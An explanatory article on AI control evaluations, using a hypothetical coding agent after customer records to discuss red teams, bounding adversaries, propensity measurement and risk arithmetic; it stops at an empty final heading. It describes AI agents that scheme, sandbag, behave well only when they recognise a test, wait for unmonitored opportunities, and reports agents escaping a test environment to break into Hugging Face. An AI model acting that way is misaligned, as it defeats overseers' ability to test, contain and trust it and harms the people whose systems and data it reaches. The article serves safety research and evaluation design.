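# Control evaluations: testing containment against an AI's full capability and worst propensities

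## What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation tests whether the measures around an AI system would still contain it if the system worked against them. Companies have begun to give AI systems work that used to require an employee with a login, such as writing software, running commands on company machines, and looking things up in internal records. A system with that much access can do harm if it pursues something its owners never wanted. Owners therefore use containment measures, which limit or catch harmful actions. For example, they withhold permissions, run software that watches for odd behaviour, and have people check the riskier steps. In a control evaluation, testers have an AI system try to defeat those measures in a setting where success hurts nobody, and count how often it gets through. The approach dates from work on AI control in 2023.

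Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that makes plans, works through tasks of many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Suppose a company has a coding agent that fixes bugs and writes tests. The agent works in a restricted environment, a closed-off set of machines with a copy of the code but no login for the live databases. The company logs every command the agent runs, and an engineer must approve any command that looks risky, such as a request for a new permission, before it runs. The company wants to prevent the agent from getting at its customers' names, addresses and payment details, which are stored elsewhere on its network.

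Whether that could happen depends on whether the agent is able to do it, whether it tends to do that sort of thing, and whether the environment, the log and the engineer would stop it if it tried. This division comes from *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) that sorts safety evaluations into those of capability, propensity and control. The review offers the division as an aid to clear thinking and concedes that real tests often mix the three.

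### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when evaluators do everything possible to bring out its best performance. Many evaluations instead measure a model with roughly the prompts and tools it will have in use, which is what a buyer needs to know. Someone worried about harm needs to know the most it can do, so Grey and Segerie reserve the strongest elicitation for dangerous capabilities. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, training and scaffolding (software that feeds a model its instructions and carries out its outputs) to draw out a behaviour.

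Singapore AISI point out that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A capability result is an upper bound, or "ceiling", only if we also assume that the elicitation missed very little.

For the coding agent, evaluators would build a practice network containing fake customer records, leave out the log and the reviewer, and tell the agent plainly to fetch the records. They would give it good tools and many attempts. They would prefer to use a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply without refusing, because a refusal wouldn't show whether the agent was able to get the records.

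Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a web edition of part of the same review, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. Neither its coding skill nor its restraint could be inferred from evidence of the other. To learn about the coding agent's propensities, evaluators would give it everyday bug reports and say nothing about customer data. They would put a few fake records where the agent could access them, make one of the bugs easier to reproduce using a customer's record, and count how often the agent takes the record when it could have asked permission or made up a test case.

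Capability and propensity can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one of Grey and Segerie's examples, a model that makes more true statements than its predecessor may be more honest, or it may just know more. They also mention an agent that cheated on a research task meant to measure its skill, so the evaluators couldn't tell from that run whether it had the skill. Similarly, if the coding agent leaves the records alone for a month, it might have a settled tendency to do so, or it might never have worked out where they were.

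Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. They start from item response theory, a family of statistical models for test results. A test-taker of ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

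where $a$ sets how sharply the chance climbs around the point $\theta = b$, at which it is one half. More ability never hurts. More of a propensity can, so for propensities they replace the single difficulty with a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The paper's example is a choice between a certain 10 dollars, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth the most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and a model can fail to choose it by taking too little risk or too much. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

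Designers of a control evaluation need to name a harm before they can decide which propensity is worst, whereas maximum capability is the top of a single scale. For example, a reckless coding agent might go straight for the customer records and set off every alarm on the way, in which case a more patient agent would be more dangerous.

There is some evidence that capabilities and propensities need separate measurement. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success on tasks better from the two together than from either alone. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), specifies that the propensity that helped was a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on tests in which half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied. This evidence is modest. The other three traits in the first study were risk aversion, introversion and a preference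 for red over blue, and the researchers created the differences by prompting models up and down each scale. They did not measure an inclination to get around a company's safeguards.

### Where the two meet

Grey and Segerie place control evaluations at the intersection of capability and propensity evaluations, and say in a footnote that elicitation should aim for "max capabilities and worst propensities". This is a design rule with no experiment behind it, but it determines most of how the test works. A red team builds the most dangerous version of the AI system it can, and a blue team supplies the containment measures. The test then estimates how likely the system is to succeed if it tries its hardest to cause the harm. A company can compare that estimate with a limit it chose beforehand. The review's example is a chance below 0.1 per cent of data exfiltration, meaning data leaving without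 authorisation, over the whole life of a deployment.

For harm that a system brings about deliberately, the arithmetic is short:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, aims to reduce the probability that a model tries to cause harm, while containment aims to reduce the probability that it succeeds if it tries. A control evaluation estimates the second probability and sets the first to 1, because present tests cannot rule out that a model would try.

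"Control" is also used more loosely. Singapore AISI's glossary defines it as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and the definition doesn't include an adversary. A company may have a good deal of control in that sense without having run a control evaluation.

In the coding agent's control evaluation, the evaluators restore every safeguard the company relies on: the restricted environment, the log, and the engineer who approves risky commands. The customer records are still fake, but the evaluators now instruct or train the agent to go after them and give it all the help they can. A run counts against the company if the agent reaches the records before anything stops it.

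The three results can differ widely. In an invented example, the agent fetches the records in 40 of 50 attempts on the open practice network, takes them once in 2,000 everyday bug reports, and reaches them in 3 of 100 runs against the full containment. The agent looks alarming by the first figure and harmless by the second, but only the third measures the containment. The third is much lower than the first because the containment stopped most of the attempts, and it does not depend on the second because the evaluators did not wait for the agent to misbehave on its own.

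If the first figure had been 0 of 50, under elicitation that the company had good reason to trust, the company might have stopped there, because an agent that cannot get the records even when nobody is watching needs little containment.

### The adversary is the AI system

In a control evaluation, the adversary is the AI system. Grey and Segerie say people commonly confuse this with a human attacker, such as a hacker or a customer who tricks a chatbot. They classify attacks by people as misuse, including data poisoning (planting bad examples in a model's training data) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model will read).

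Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, sort dangers partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that the developer never intended. A third group is plain mistakes. If the coding agent opens a table of customer records because someone gave it a name that suggested test data, there is no adversary anywhere, and ordinary testing is the remedy. (Their fourth group, structural risks, arises among many people and systems with no single one at fault.)

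"Knowingly" here covers a model that acts, as if by instinct, on a bias it absorbed in training, and also one that has come to believe the harmful action is good. The model doesn't have to be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more resources or more freedom of action can help a system finish whatever task it already has. The coding agent might go after customer records only because real data would make a test that keeps failing pass.

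Which defences count depends on who the adversary is. If a person is trying to misuse the model, its training to refuse harmful requests is one of the defences, and Shah and colleagues list that training first among their deployment measures against misuse. If the model itself is the adversary, its refusals offer no protection, and the only defences left are those the company has built around it.

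An outsider also has to break in, whereas the coding agent is already inside, with a copy of the code and a stream of legitimate work. Shah and colleagues therefore treat the AI system as an "untrusted insider", an idea from computer security, where the usual insider is an employee. They see one advantage over the human case, which is that AI systems will probably do narrower jobs than employees, so a company can give them more fine-grained permissions.

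In the control evaluation that Shah and colleagues describe, a red team fine-tunes or prompts a model to try to cause harm, or a harmless proxy for it, and then observes how far the model gets. The red team stands in for whatever might have made the model dangerous.

Official rules only partly reflect this distinction. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, counts AI models and systems among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. It also requires developers to test their safety mitigations under adversarial pressure, but its two examples, fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its refusals), typically involve a human attacker. A developer could carry out both tests well and still not know whether the coding agent's environment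 would contain the agent.

Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the company. Shah and colleagues would use both kinds of defence in such a case.

### A system, not a model

Singapore AISI defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, usually after learning from data, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components to make something people can use. According to Grey and Segerie, these components include the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request, the scaffolding, and the databases from which the model can retrieve material. A control evaluation of a model on its own would have nothing to test, because the model has no permissions and nobody is watching it.

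The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists affordances as a source of risk separate from capabilities and propensities. Affordances are what a model's circumstances allow it to do, and they depend on factors such as access to tools, computing power and the degree of human oversight. The same model could answer questions in a chat window at one company and hold administrator rights at another. A control evaluation could produce very different figures for the two deployments, even if the model's capabilities and propensities were identical in both.

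The engineer who reviews the coding agent's requests is also part of the system. If the agent sends forty approval requests before lunch and the engineer reads only the first ten carefully, the containment has a weakness that testing the model alone will not reveal. An evaluation that replaces this engineer with a rested volunteer who has one request to consider is testing a better system than the company has. The evaluation will also make the containment look stronger than it is if the agent has fewer tools in the test than at work.

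Because results can depend heavily on configuration, Singapore AISI wants evaluation reports to record the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. For the coding agent, this would include the rule that decides which commands go to the engineer. If the company later connects the agent to its support desk, where customers' emails arrive, the old result no longer describes the system in use, even though the model is unchanged.

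## Why the test assumes full capability and the worst propensities

A control evaluation puts the chance of an attempt at 1, and estimates the chance of success from the most dangerous attempts the red team can produce. Let $q$ be the probability of an attempt in one run, $s_{\text{model}}$ the probability that the model's own attempt would get past the containment, and $s_{\text{red}}$ the success rate of the red team's version of the model. Then

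$$P(\text{harm}) = q \times s_{\text{model}} \;\le\; s_{\text{model}} \;\le\; s_{\text{red}}$$

The first inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. The second assumes that the red team's version of the model is at least as dangerous as the real model would be. Such a stand-in is called a bounding adversary, a term from *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* by Redwood Research, a research organisation that did much of the early work on AI control. The stand-in can be slightly less dangerous than the real model if the company leaves a safety margin between the measured rate and the highest rate it would accept.

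The test stops short of the most cautious assumption, that every attempt succeeds, because the estimated risk would then always be 1 and no containment measure could lower it. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* gives the example of an early experiment in which a red team's attacks sometimes got past every safeguard. The researchers used the share of attacks that got through as a cautious estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the safeguards were worthless.

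Take the coding agent again, with invented figures. Evaluators watch 1,000 everyday runs and see no attempt to reach the customer records. If the true attempt rate were $q$, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be $(1-q)^{1000}$, which drops to 5 per cent when $q$ is about 0.3 per cent. So 0.3 per cent is a 95 per cent upper bound on the attempt rate. A red team then tells the agent to go after the records, with only the restricted environment in its way, and it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. When the company adds the log and the reviewing engineer, the success rate falls to 2 per cent. The chance of harm in a single run is then:

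| | Restricted environment only (40% success) | Log and engineer added (2% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate from the 1,000 runs (0.3%) | 0.12% | 0.006% |
| Attempt rate set to 1 | 40% | 2% |

The extra containment divides the risk by 20 in both rows. Trusting the measured propensity divides the risk by more than 300, but only if the measurement is right. If a company relied on the measurement alone and it was wrong, the company could face a 40 per cent risk where it expected 0.12 per cent. With the log and the engineer in place, the risk after the same mistake would be 2 per cent.

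### What 1,000 clean runs are worth

The 0.3 per cent holds only if the agent behaves in deployment as it did in the tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately simple model to explore what happens if it doesn't. A company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it sees no insecure code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. There is initially an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would rather write insecure code once in use. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1 per cent of tasks, it would almost never pass, so a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

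Suppose the assistant chooses its rate to get the most insecure code into use. If it cannot tell a test from real work, its best choice is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about 10 vulnerabilities over the 10,000 uses. Its rate of 0.1 per cent is still below the 0.3 per cent bound.

The bound fails when the assistant can tell tests from real use, because it can then behave perfectly in every test and misbehave in every real use. The bound also fails if only some real work contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, because the assistant can behave well until it sees one, and no number of extra tests will expose it.

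Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of clean records in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They define scheming as an AI system pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically, and they split the risk into three factors: the chance that a system can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. A clean record is evidence about the second factor. They don't think a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) can yet rest mainly on that factor, although it can lend support.

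One of their reasons is that a scheming system might leave bait alone because it suspects a test, or because it believes the opportunity is real but judges the risk of discovery too high. Or it might act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. Such a system would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 runs without an attempt, and then a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in the next 10,000.

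### Two readings of "worst propensities"

Grey and Segerie's review allows two readings of the instruction to test for the worst propensities, because it defines propensities as what models do by default but describes control evaluations as tests of a model that is trying to cause harm.

On one reading, the evaluators assume hostile intent. They instruct or train the coding agent to try to get the records in every run, whatever it would have done by itself. They can then claim that if the agent ever tries, it will get past the containment no more than 2 per cent of the time, provided the red team was good enough. This claim does not depend on whether the 1,000 everyday runs were representative. The result is not evidence that the agent is hostile, and the 2 per cent is not a forecast of how often it will get the records in ordinary use.

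On the other reading, the evaluators leave the agent unprompted, put it in many different conditions and take the worst tendency it shows. Suppose they run it 1,000 times in each of five conditions, including a tight deadline and a missing permission, and count 0, 0, 3, 11 and 0 attempts. The worst rate is 1.1 per cent, which with full containment gives a risk of 0.022 per cent a run, before any allowance for sampling error. This is an estimate about the agent the company actually has, and it can help evaluators compare two models or decide which harm to test for. But it is a weak upper bound, because deployment will bring conditions beyond the five tested.

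The first reading is the one that matches the formula with $q$ set to 1. It has a gap of its own, which is harm that happens without any attempt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) keeps the two apart in an example safety case for a company named RobotCorp. The case allows a chance of 1 in 20,000 that harm arises without human malice, gives half of that to scheming and half to mistakes, and leaves the mistakes to a separate safety case. If $s$ is the success rate of attempts and $m$ is the probability that a run without an attempt ends in the same harm by mistake, then

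$$P(\text{harm}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,m \;\le\; \max(s, m)$$

A control evaluation therefore bounds the whole risk only if $m$ is no larger than $s$. That is likely when $s$ is 2 per cent. If containment reduced $s$ to 1 in 40,000, ordinary mistakes could easily become the larger danger. The agent might also accidentally cause harm that no red team was attempting, such as deleting the code it was supposed to fix.

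*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) documents the same gap in a real safety case. Google DeepMind's main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but its argument covered only harm through scheming. The review also found no worked examples or data to support the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. A control evaluation should test whether oversight would prevent such harm.

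### When more of a trait is less dangerous

The usual argument for the second inequality, $s_{\text{model}} \le s_{\text{red}}$, is that a more capable agent with a stronger dangerous propensity must be more dangerous. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) explicitly assumes half of this in its mathematics, namely that a higher rate of alignment error cannot lower the risk of catastrophe.

The assumption is fairly safe for capability, because a more capable agent can do whatever a less capable one can, so its best attempt should be at least as good. But the red team may not have found that best attempt. Balesni and colleagues think it plausible that red teams are currently better at subverting containment than the models they stand in for, but they know of no reliable way to show this. A red team can learn from its failures, whereas a deployed model that fails once will probably have alerted its owners.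 The red team can also read the company's security procedures and use tools that the model lacks.

For propensities the idea can fail badly. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, the rate $p$ at which the assistant misbehaves is itself a propensity. The expected number of vulnerabilities that reach real use is the chance of passing all the tests times the number planted afterwards:

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

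This comes to 0.9 vulnerabilities at a rate of 0.01 per cent and 3.7 at 0.1 per cent. At 1 per cent it drops to 0.004, because an assistant that misbehaves that often almost never passes. A red team that assumed the worst assistant is the one that misbehaves most often would have chosen the least dangerous of the three rates.

The same thing can happen after deployment if the company shuts the agent down at the first detected attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success in 95 runs out of 100, and a 21 per cent chance in the other five. An agent that makes an attempt in every run has an average chance of 2 per cent per attempt, and usually fails on its first try. An agent that can recognise the five good runs and waits for one has a 21 per cent chance. The 2 per cent still bounds the average risk per run, but it far understates the risk that the deployment ever goes wrong.

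The two-sided model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describes this pattern in general. Success becomes unlikely when the strength of the propensity, $\theta$, falls below $b_l$ or rises above $b_u$. In full, with $r = (b_u - b_l)/2$ for half the distance between the limits,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(a' r)^2}, \qquad a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1$$

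$\sigma$ and $a$ are as before, and the denominator gives the curve a peak of 1 halfway between the limits. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ steepens the curve when the limits are close together, which keeps the chance of success at each limit near one half.

They explain the need for these adjustments with a system that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, the slightest liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong liking does. The range of acceptable bias is narrower in the first case, but a system without the bias chooses correctly in both, so both curves should reach 1.

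Now let "success" mean that the coding agent reaches the customer records, and let $\theta$ be its boldness on a scale from −3 to 3. Suppose the records are well within its ability, the limits are −1 and 1, and $a$ is 2. An agent with a boldness of 0 always succeeds. At 1 it succeeds about 52 per cent of the time, at 2 about 2.5 per cent, and at 3 about 0.06 per cent. A red team that trained the agent to be as bold as possible would report that containment was almost perfect.

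Evaluators can avoid this problem by searching the whole scale and using the value of $\theta$ that does the most harm. An agent told to get the records, and left free to choose how, can do some of this searching itself. Evaluators are more likely to miss the most harmful value when they pick a single trait and turn it up. Prompts also don't always turn a trait up reliably. In most of the tests that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran, the measured trait closely followed the strength of the instruction, but one small model's risk aversion and introversion did not rise steadily when the prompts asked for more. They tested only mild traits, so it is still unknown how often dangerous propensities have an upper limit of this kind.

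Traits can also combine. Grey and Segerie warn that an ability to recognise tests and an ability to deceive may each look manageable, but a model with both could hide its capabilities until testing ends. In another invented example, patience alone might raise the agent's success rate to 3 per cent and secrecy alone to 4 per cent, while the two together raise it to 25 per cent. Testing each trait separately at its worst would give too low a bound, 4 per cent. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because five traits at seven levels each make 16,807 combinations, or nearly 1.7 million runs at 100 runs per combination.

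Evaluators also have no formula for calculating the combined effect from separate tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines several properties that might contribute to people losing control of AI systems, but it offers no overall estimate because there is no validated model of how the properties combine. A red team therefore has to search for the dangerous combinations, and the reliability of its bound depends on how well it searches.

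### Whether worst-case scores measure anything

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) objects that finding a model's worst behaviour does not measure its propensities. The paper treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which are properties defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. Measuring its fragility requires finding out how the chance of breaking changes with the force of the blow.

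For AI systems they write this as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$, given the features $\pi$ of the situation and the fixed properties $\theta$ of the system (here $\theta$ may cover many properties, not just one trait). A capability is a disposition whose probability changes with the difficulty of the task. For a propensity, it changes with the incentives.

To measure the coding agent's propensity in this way, evaluators would choose an incentive they think matters, such as the time a customer record would save, and vary it. Suppose the agent takes a record in 0 per cent of runs when doing so saves nothing, 0.1 per cent when it saves ten minutes, 0.8 per cent when it saves an hour and 5 per cent when it saves a day. A worst-case score keeps only the 5 per cent, which is not enough to work out how the agent behaves when a record saves ten minutes, or to make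 a reasonable guess about how it would behave if a record saved a week. Voudouris and colleagues add that adversarial testing cannot distinguish what a system does only under contrived provocation from what it would do reliably.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the worst tendency seen across conditions as a bound, since the worst rate in five conditions has no known relation to the rate in a sixth. It matters less if the evaluators assume hostile intent, because they set $q$ to 1 rather than measuring it. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish a fragile glass from a fragile glass in a protective box, and ask evaluators to be clear about which they are testing. A control evaluation tests the glass in its box, and evaluators can find out whether the box survives a hard blow without measuring exactly how fragile the glass is.

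Their criticism still applies to the success rate. The 2 per cent is an average over the tasks the red team happened to use, and it may not predict well what happens on tasks with more steps or on days when the engineer is busier. Evaluators could vary the number of steps and the engineer's workload and report how the success rate changes, which would be more useful than a single figure.

Voudouris and colleagues also criticise the common use of item response theory in AI testing, in which researchers infer the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the systems from the same results. A question then counts as difficult only because many systems failed it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Voudouris and colleagues' paper, avoid this problem by using written rubrics to set the limits for each question before testing. They then find the value of $\theta$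 that makes the model's answers most likely.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Assuming the worst propensities makes a risk target much harder to meet. Suppose a company wants the risk from its coding agent to be below 0.01 per cent a run. If it trusts its propensity measurement, it estimates the risk at 0.006 per cent, which already meets the target. If it assumes an attempt in every run, the estimate rises to 2 per cent and the company needs containment 200 times as good. It might achieve that by having an engineer approve every command, but then the agent would save hardly any work.

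Much of this objection comes from people who work on control themselves. Redwood Research reports that AI companies consider its assumptions too burdensome. These include that AI systems consistently try to subvert the safeguards, know exactly which safeguards are in use, and can plan very well without leaving a readable trace. Redwood doubts that most of the risk comes from situations where all of these assumptions hold. It also thinks they distort the choice of safeguards, because a cheap measure that would work well against a less perfect adversary gets too little credit. In one project, researchers needed a lot of computation to find the adversary's best strategy, and Redwood calls it absurd to think that the AI system could have solved the same problem without visible reasoning.

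It is also unclear whether such intentions are likely enough to justify the expense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* assumes that resources are limited and that not every imaginable risk deserves them. It rates the evidence for each property that might contribute to loss of control as "weakly plausible" at best.

In that rating scheme, however, "weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the risk but is of low quality, not that the probability is low. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues more broadly for pessimism because a system can have an excellent average record and still have rare, severe failures, especially when part of the risk is adversarial. The paper draws a comparison with nuclear regulators, who require several layers of defence and want an explicit analysis of the uncertainty,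 instead of judging safety by expected outcomes or a single best estimate.

The coding agent's figures show why uncertainty about the propensity counts for so much. Suppose the company is 90 per cent sure of its measured attempt rate, and that if the measurement is wrong the agent attempts in every run. The overall risk is then

$$0.9 \times 0.006\% + 0.1 \times 2\% \approx 0.2\%$$

Nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the measurement is wrong. That chance would have to fall below about 0.3 per cent before it stopped being the larger contributor. Assuming an attempt in every run is harsh, but if the agent made an attempt in one run in ten when the measurement was wrong, the contribution would still be 0.02 per cent, more than three times the figure the company hoped to rely on.

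Redwood Research gives further reasons for keeping these assumptions in at least some control research. Safeguards that hold against the worst adversary will also hold against a lesser one. The abilities in question are hard to test, so a developer allowed to argue that its AI lacks them could easily reach a flawed conclusion, by accident or on purpose. Redwood compares the assumptions to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It suggests that about half of control research should make these assumptions. It is less keen on them than it used to be, mainly because it doubts that companies will produce safety cases that outsiders could check.

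A compromise is to still assume that the adversary tries, but be less pessimistic about what it can do. In *AI Control Safety Cases*, Korbak (2025) calls it "overly conservative" to prepare early systems for the best attacks known to humans, and wants a red team that is only a little stronger than the model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has published a framework for matching the red team's powers to the agent's actual capabilities, so that containment costs less. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies similar reasoning to human attackers. Its red team has at least the access and information that novice attackers would have, so the result is a cautious bound for novices but not necessarily for experts.

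These proposals lower $s_{\text{red}}$ towards $s_{\text{model}}$ and leave $q$ at 1. They are a safe way to save money only if the evaluators know what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cautions that a model may perform much better in real use than in a controlled test. Korbak argues that for systems that surpass human experts in every field, a red team could never be confident that it had found the attacks that matter. In that case $s_{\text{red}}$ might be lower than $s_{\text{model}}$, and assuming an attempt in every run would not make up for it.

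## Choosing the harm, the containment measures and the test conditions

A red team's success rate means little unless evaluators have decided what counts as success, which safeguards are running, and what help the red team gets. Redwood Research's essay on when elicitation bounds risk divides the planning into four steps: specify a risk metric, build a proxy task, elicit, and extrapolate. In its example, a control evaluation of models that write software, the metric was proportional to the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model would insert over a whole deployment. The proxy task was a set of programming problems in which a model tried to insert backdoors while being monitored. A red team prompted the model to carry out promising attacks, and the researchers used statistics and game theory to turn the results into a cautious estimate for real use.

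### From a harm to a number

"The agent misuses customer data" is too vague to measure, because it is unclear whether misuse includes opening one record and closing it again, or copying a record into a log that never leaves the company's network. The company could decide that the agent has succeeded as soon as it can read any part of any customer record. This yes-or-no metric suits a harm where the first leak is already unacceptable, while a count, such as backdoors per month, suits a harm that grows with repetition.

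The company also has to choose between the risk per attempt and the risk over the life of the deployment. Suppose it shuts the agent down for good the first time it catches an attempt. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that the company catches it first. All other attempts fail without anyone noticing, so the agent can try again. If every attempt has the same odds, the chance $L$ that the agent eventually gets the records is

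$$L = s + (1 - s - d)L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{s}{s+d}$$

With $s$ at 2 per cent and $d$ at 88 per cent, $L$ is about 2.2 per cent. If $d$ is 18 per cent, $L$ rises to 10 per cent, although a single attempt is no more likely to succeed. A safeguard that blocks an attempt silently therefore protects less than one that also raises an alarm, and evaluators who record only successes will miss the difference.

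The proxy task for the coding agent is a practice network with fake records. Redwood Research allows a proxy to contain easier parts of the dangerous task, and for an upper bound it makes sense to make the proxy too easy rather than too hard. If the real records are three systems away from the agent, evaluators can put the fake ones one system away. An agent that fails at the short route should fail at the long one too. The bug reports still have to be real work, because a hostile agent would hide its attempts among ordinary commands. The fake records should also look real, or the agent may not recognise them as its target.

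In the third step, elicitation, the red team sets the agent on the fake records. The fourth is to work out what the result implies for the real deployment. A list of the differences between the two helps, with a note of which way each one pushes the result. In an invented example:

| Condition | In the test | In deployment | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the records | One system away | Three systems away | Too high |
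| Agent's instructions | Get the records | Fix bugs | Too high |
| Engineer's workload | 10 requests a day | 40 requests a day | Too low |
| Length of a run | 2 hours | 2 days | Too low |

The first two differences make the containment look worse than it is, which is acceptable in an upper bound, but the last two make it look better. Evaluators have no reason to think the errors cancel out, so they should remove the last two differences before the first run.

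The length of a run appears to matter a good deal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and eventually join other agents in unsanctioned activity. A two-hour test of an agent that can work for two days could miss most of this behavior.

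### Whom the red team stands in for

A bounding adversary can stand in for a person or for the model itself, and Redwood Research treats these as separate problems.

"Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get a model to do by prompting it, training it or giving it tools. Evaluators judge whether the red team is good enough by comparing its labour and skill with those of the people it represents. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors represents lone terrorists, and the contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled. If outsiders publish a better method, the contractors can read about it too. But no red team could represent everyone who does machine learning research, so the argument fails for a model that anyone can download and improve for years.

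"Generalization-bounding" elicitation deals with the possibility that something in deployment will bring out dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. Evaluators replace the model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might. For example, if the model may have been sandbagging (performing below its true capability on an evaluation), the stand-in has to show what the model could do if it stopped. Evaluators then have to judge whether the elicitation brought out everything the model can do, which Redwood considers much harder to assess than a count.

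A control evaluation needs the second kind of adversary, although evaluators use the same techniques for both. If contractors posed as customers and sent the coding agent 500 bug reports with hidden instructions to fetch the records, the company would learn only how well the agent resists malicious customers. A company worried about both the customers and the agent needs a separate bound for each.

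Anthropic's pilot risk report on its Claude models from summer 2025 covered only harm caused largely by the models' own actions, and excluded cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central part. Stating this limit in writing makes it harder for anyone to later cite the result as evidence about misuse.

### What is on trial, and what the red team gets

Evaluators must decide whether each safeguard is part of the test. Since the test assumes the agent attempts the harm in every run, a safeguard that works by making the agent less inclined to misbehave should get no credit.

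OpenAI's findings after July include one safeguard that reduces a model's propensity to cause harm and one that contains it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is a large improvement in propensity, but an agent already set on causing harm could ignore the instructions. OpenAI also replayed runs from the incident past a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This reviewer counts as containment because it works whether or not the agent cooperates. The replay is still weaker evidence than a control evaluation, because the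 agents in those runs were not trying to get past the reviewer.

Evaluators should test the safeguards together. Suppose the company's log monitor and its engineer would each miss 10 per cent of attempts. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of attempts get past both, but if the same well-disguised commands fool both, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the miss rates would give 1 per cent in either case. OpenAI concluded from the incident that each security goal needs several controls that do not depend on one another. Once evaluators have a figure for the full set, they can remove one safeguard at a time to see how much each contributes.

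The red team should have every tool the agent will have at work, and any that the agent could plausibly obtain. It should also know whatever the agent could find out. For example, if the coding agent's copy of the code includes the rule that decides which commands go to the engineer, the red team should get that rule.

According to OpenAI, some of the July agents learned a lot about their test in this way, by reading its published paper and code once they had reached the internet. They wrongly inferred that the scoring system would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right, so they kept attacking Hugging Face even though many already had the right answer. This complicates the assumption that the best-informed adversary is the most dangerous. A red team with perfect knowledge is the right stand-in for an agent pursuing the harm that the company has named, but testing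 with one reveals little about the damage an agent might do along the way because it has misunderstood its situation.

### The limit and how long the result lasts

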